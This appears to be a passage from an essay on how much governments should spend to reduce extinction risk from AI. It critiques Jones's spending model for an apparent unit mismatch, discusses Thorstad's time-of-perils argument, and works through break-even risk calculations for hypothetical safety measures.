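Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a one-time extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period, usually ten years. People can lower it by spending a share s of national income (GDP) every year until then:

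Remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)]

Here δ is the risk if people spend nothing, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and T is the number of years. Spending one year's GDP would remove a share ξ of the removable risk. In the main case, δ is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half. Jones values an American life at $10 million, as US government agencies do, and counts only people who are alive today.

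In the March 2025 draft, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year if the risk is 1%, and 8.3% if it is 0.5%. Solving the same equations for the risk at which the best level falls to zero gives about 0.24%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level was at least 1% of GDP a year in about 65% of them and zero in 33%. In most of the simulations where it was zero, the risk was low and the way of reducing it was ineffective.

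These spending levels are hard to reconcile with the draft's own value of life. Consider the main case:

1. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. At $85,000 per person a year, that is about $134,000 each.
2. It lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction of 0.33 percentage points.
3. At $10 million per life, this reduction is worth about $33,000 to each person.

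The cost is about four times the benefit. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, because the equations measure income over a ten-year period but measure the value of life in single years of consumption. Putting both in ten-year units makes the break-even risk ten times higher:

| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | Break-even risk with the draft's units | Break-even risk with matching units |
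|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

If the units matched, a 1% risk would justify no spending in the main case, and far fewer simulations would support spending 1% of GDP. Jones later published the work as a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI* and repeated in the chapter's abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying he cannot tell people exactly what the right number is.

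The simpler calculation at the start of the draft avoids the mismatch. For someone whose life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 6% of GDP a year. But this is the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk, and nobody knows how to remove it. The table shows that the effectiveness of spending can matter as much as the size of the risk, and there is hardly any evidence about that effectiveness.

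Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they base this on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without placing enormous value on future generations. They object that the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments could not accept.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner find that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify large investments in AI safety. In their model, it may also be better not to build the AI at all if people cannot remove the risk completely. This second conclusion can reverse if extra wealth can increase well-being without limit, because the possible gains may then outweigh the risk of extinction. People should still be willing to pay a lot for safety in that case, so the argument for safety research holds under more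 assumptions than the argument against building the AI.

### When the shape of the danger matters

A decision that gives weight to future generations depends on both the risk over the next ten years and what happens afterwards. Thorstad (2022) shows this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, where he argues that under many assumptions, a higher estimate of existential risk weakens the case for reducing it.

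A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction every century, and a policy could remove the risk for this century only:

| Risk per century | Expected centuries of survival without the policy | With the policy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, the policy prevents a much larger danger, but the gain is the same because humanity is likely to die out soon afterwards anyway. If safety costs more when the danger is greater, the policy is a worse investment in the more dangerous world.

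The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this century, humanity could expect about 1,000 more centuries once it survived this one. Removing a 50% risk this century would then gain about 500 centuries, and removing a 20% risk would gain about 200. A government that cared about the distant future would need to know whether the risk from AI is temporary or continuing, but this would matter much less to one that cared only about people alive today.

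### Whether a wide range can justify anything

A wide range seems to let people defend or oppose almost any policy by choosing a probability that suits them. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the extinction risk from AI over the next ten years. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. The measure is then worth $340 million if the risk is one in a million, but $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year, if the risk is 10%.

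Break-even risks make this harder, because people have to state the cost and effect of a particular measure before they argue about the probability. The formula is:

Break-even risk = cost / (share of the risk removed × value of the lives at stake)

The tournament provides two estimates to compare with the result. Over ten years between 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' hazard amounts to an extinction risk of about 0.015%, and the AI experts' to about 0.55%. Here are three imaginary measures that would each remove a tenth of the risk:

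| Cost of the measure | Break-even risk | Worth it at 0.015%? | Worth it at 0.55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0003% | Yes | Yes |
| $300 billion | 0.09% | No | Yes |
| $5 trillion | 1.5% | No | No |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of nearly 40, but the difference affects only the decision on the $300 billion measure. A government could adopt the first measure and reject the third without deciding which group is right. The simplest case is Baum's advice to take any action that reduces a risk and has no downside, because the break-even risk for such an action is zero.

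Even for the $300 billion measure, the government doesn't need an exact probability. Assuming one of the two groups is right, it should adopt the measure if it thinks there is at least a 14% chance that the experts are right. If it gives the two groups equal weight, the average risk is 0.28%, well above the break-even risk of 0.09%. Averaging the risks works here because the period is short and the government is comparing expected costs and benefits.

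Some arguments for action do not depend on a probability estimate. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh examines why markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction. Most of the people who would benefit live in other countries or have not been born yet, so those who pay for safety receive only a small part of the benefit. This reasoning applies whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, but it does not show how much spending would be enough.

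Break-even reasoning still requires estimating how much of the risk a measure would remove, which can be as hard as estimating the risk itself. If a measure might increase the danger, as a badly run pause in AI development could, a higher risk may make the measure less attractive. Narayanan and Kapoor also demand a public justification for measures that restrict people's freedom, which a favourable comparison of costs and benefits may not provide.

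The calculation can also show the value of better evidence. Suppose the government gives the two groups equal weight and plans to buy the $300 billion measure. If the superforecasters are right, the measure will produce only about $50 billion in benefits, a loss of $250 billion. Equal weighting puts the chance of this at 50%, so finding out in advance which group was right would be worth up to about $125 billion. For the $1 billion and $5 trillion measures, the same information would be worth nothing, because the government would make the same choice whichever group was right.
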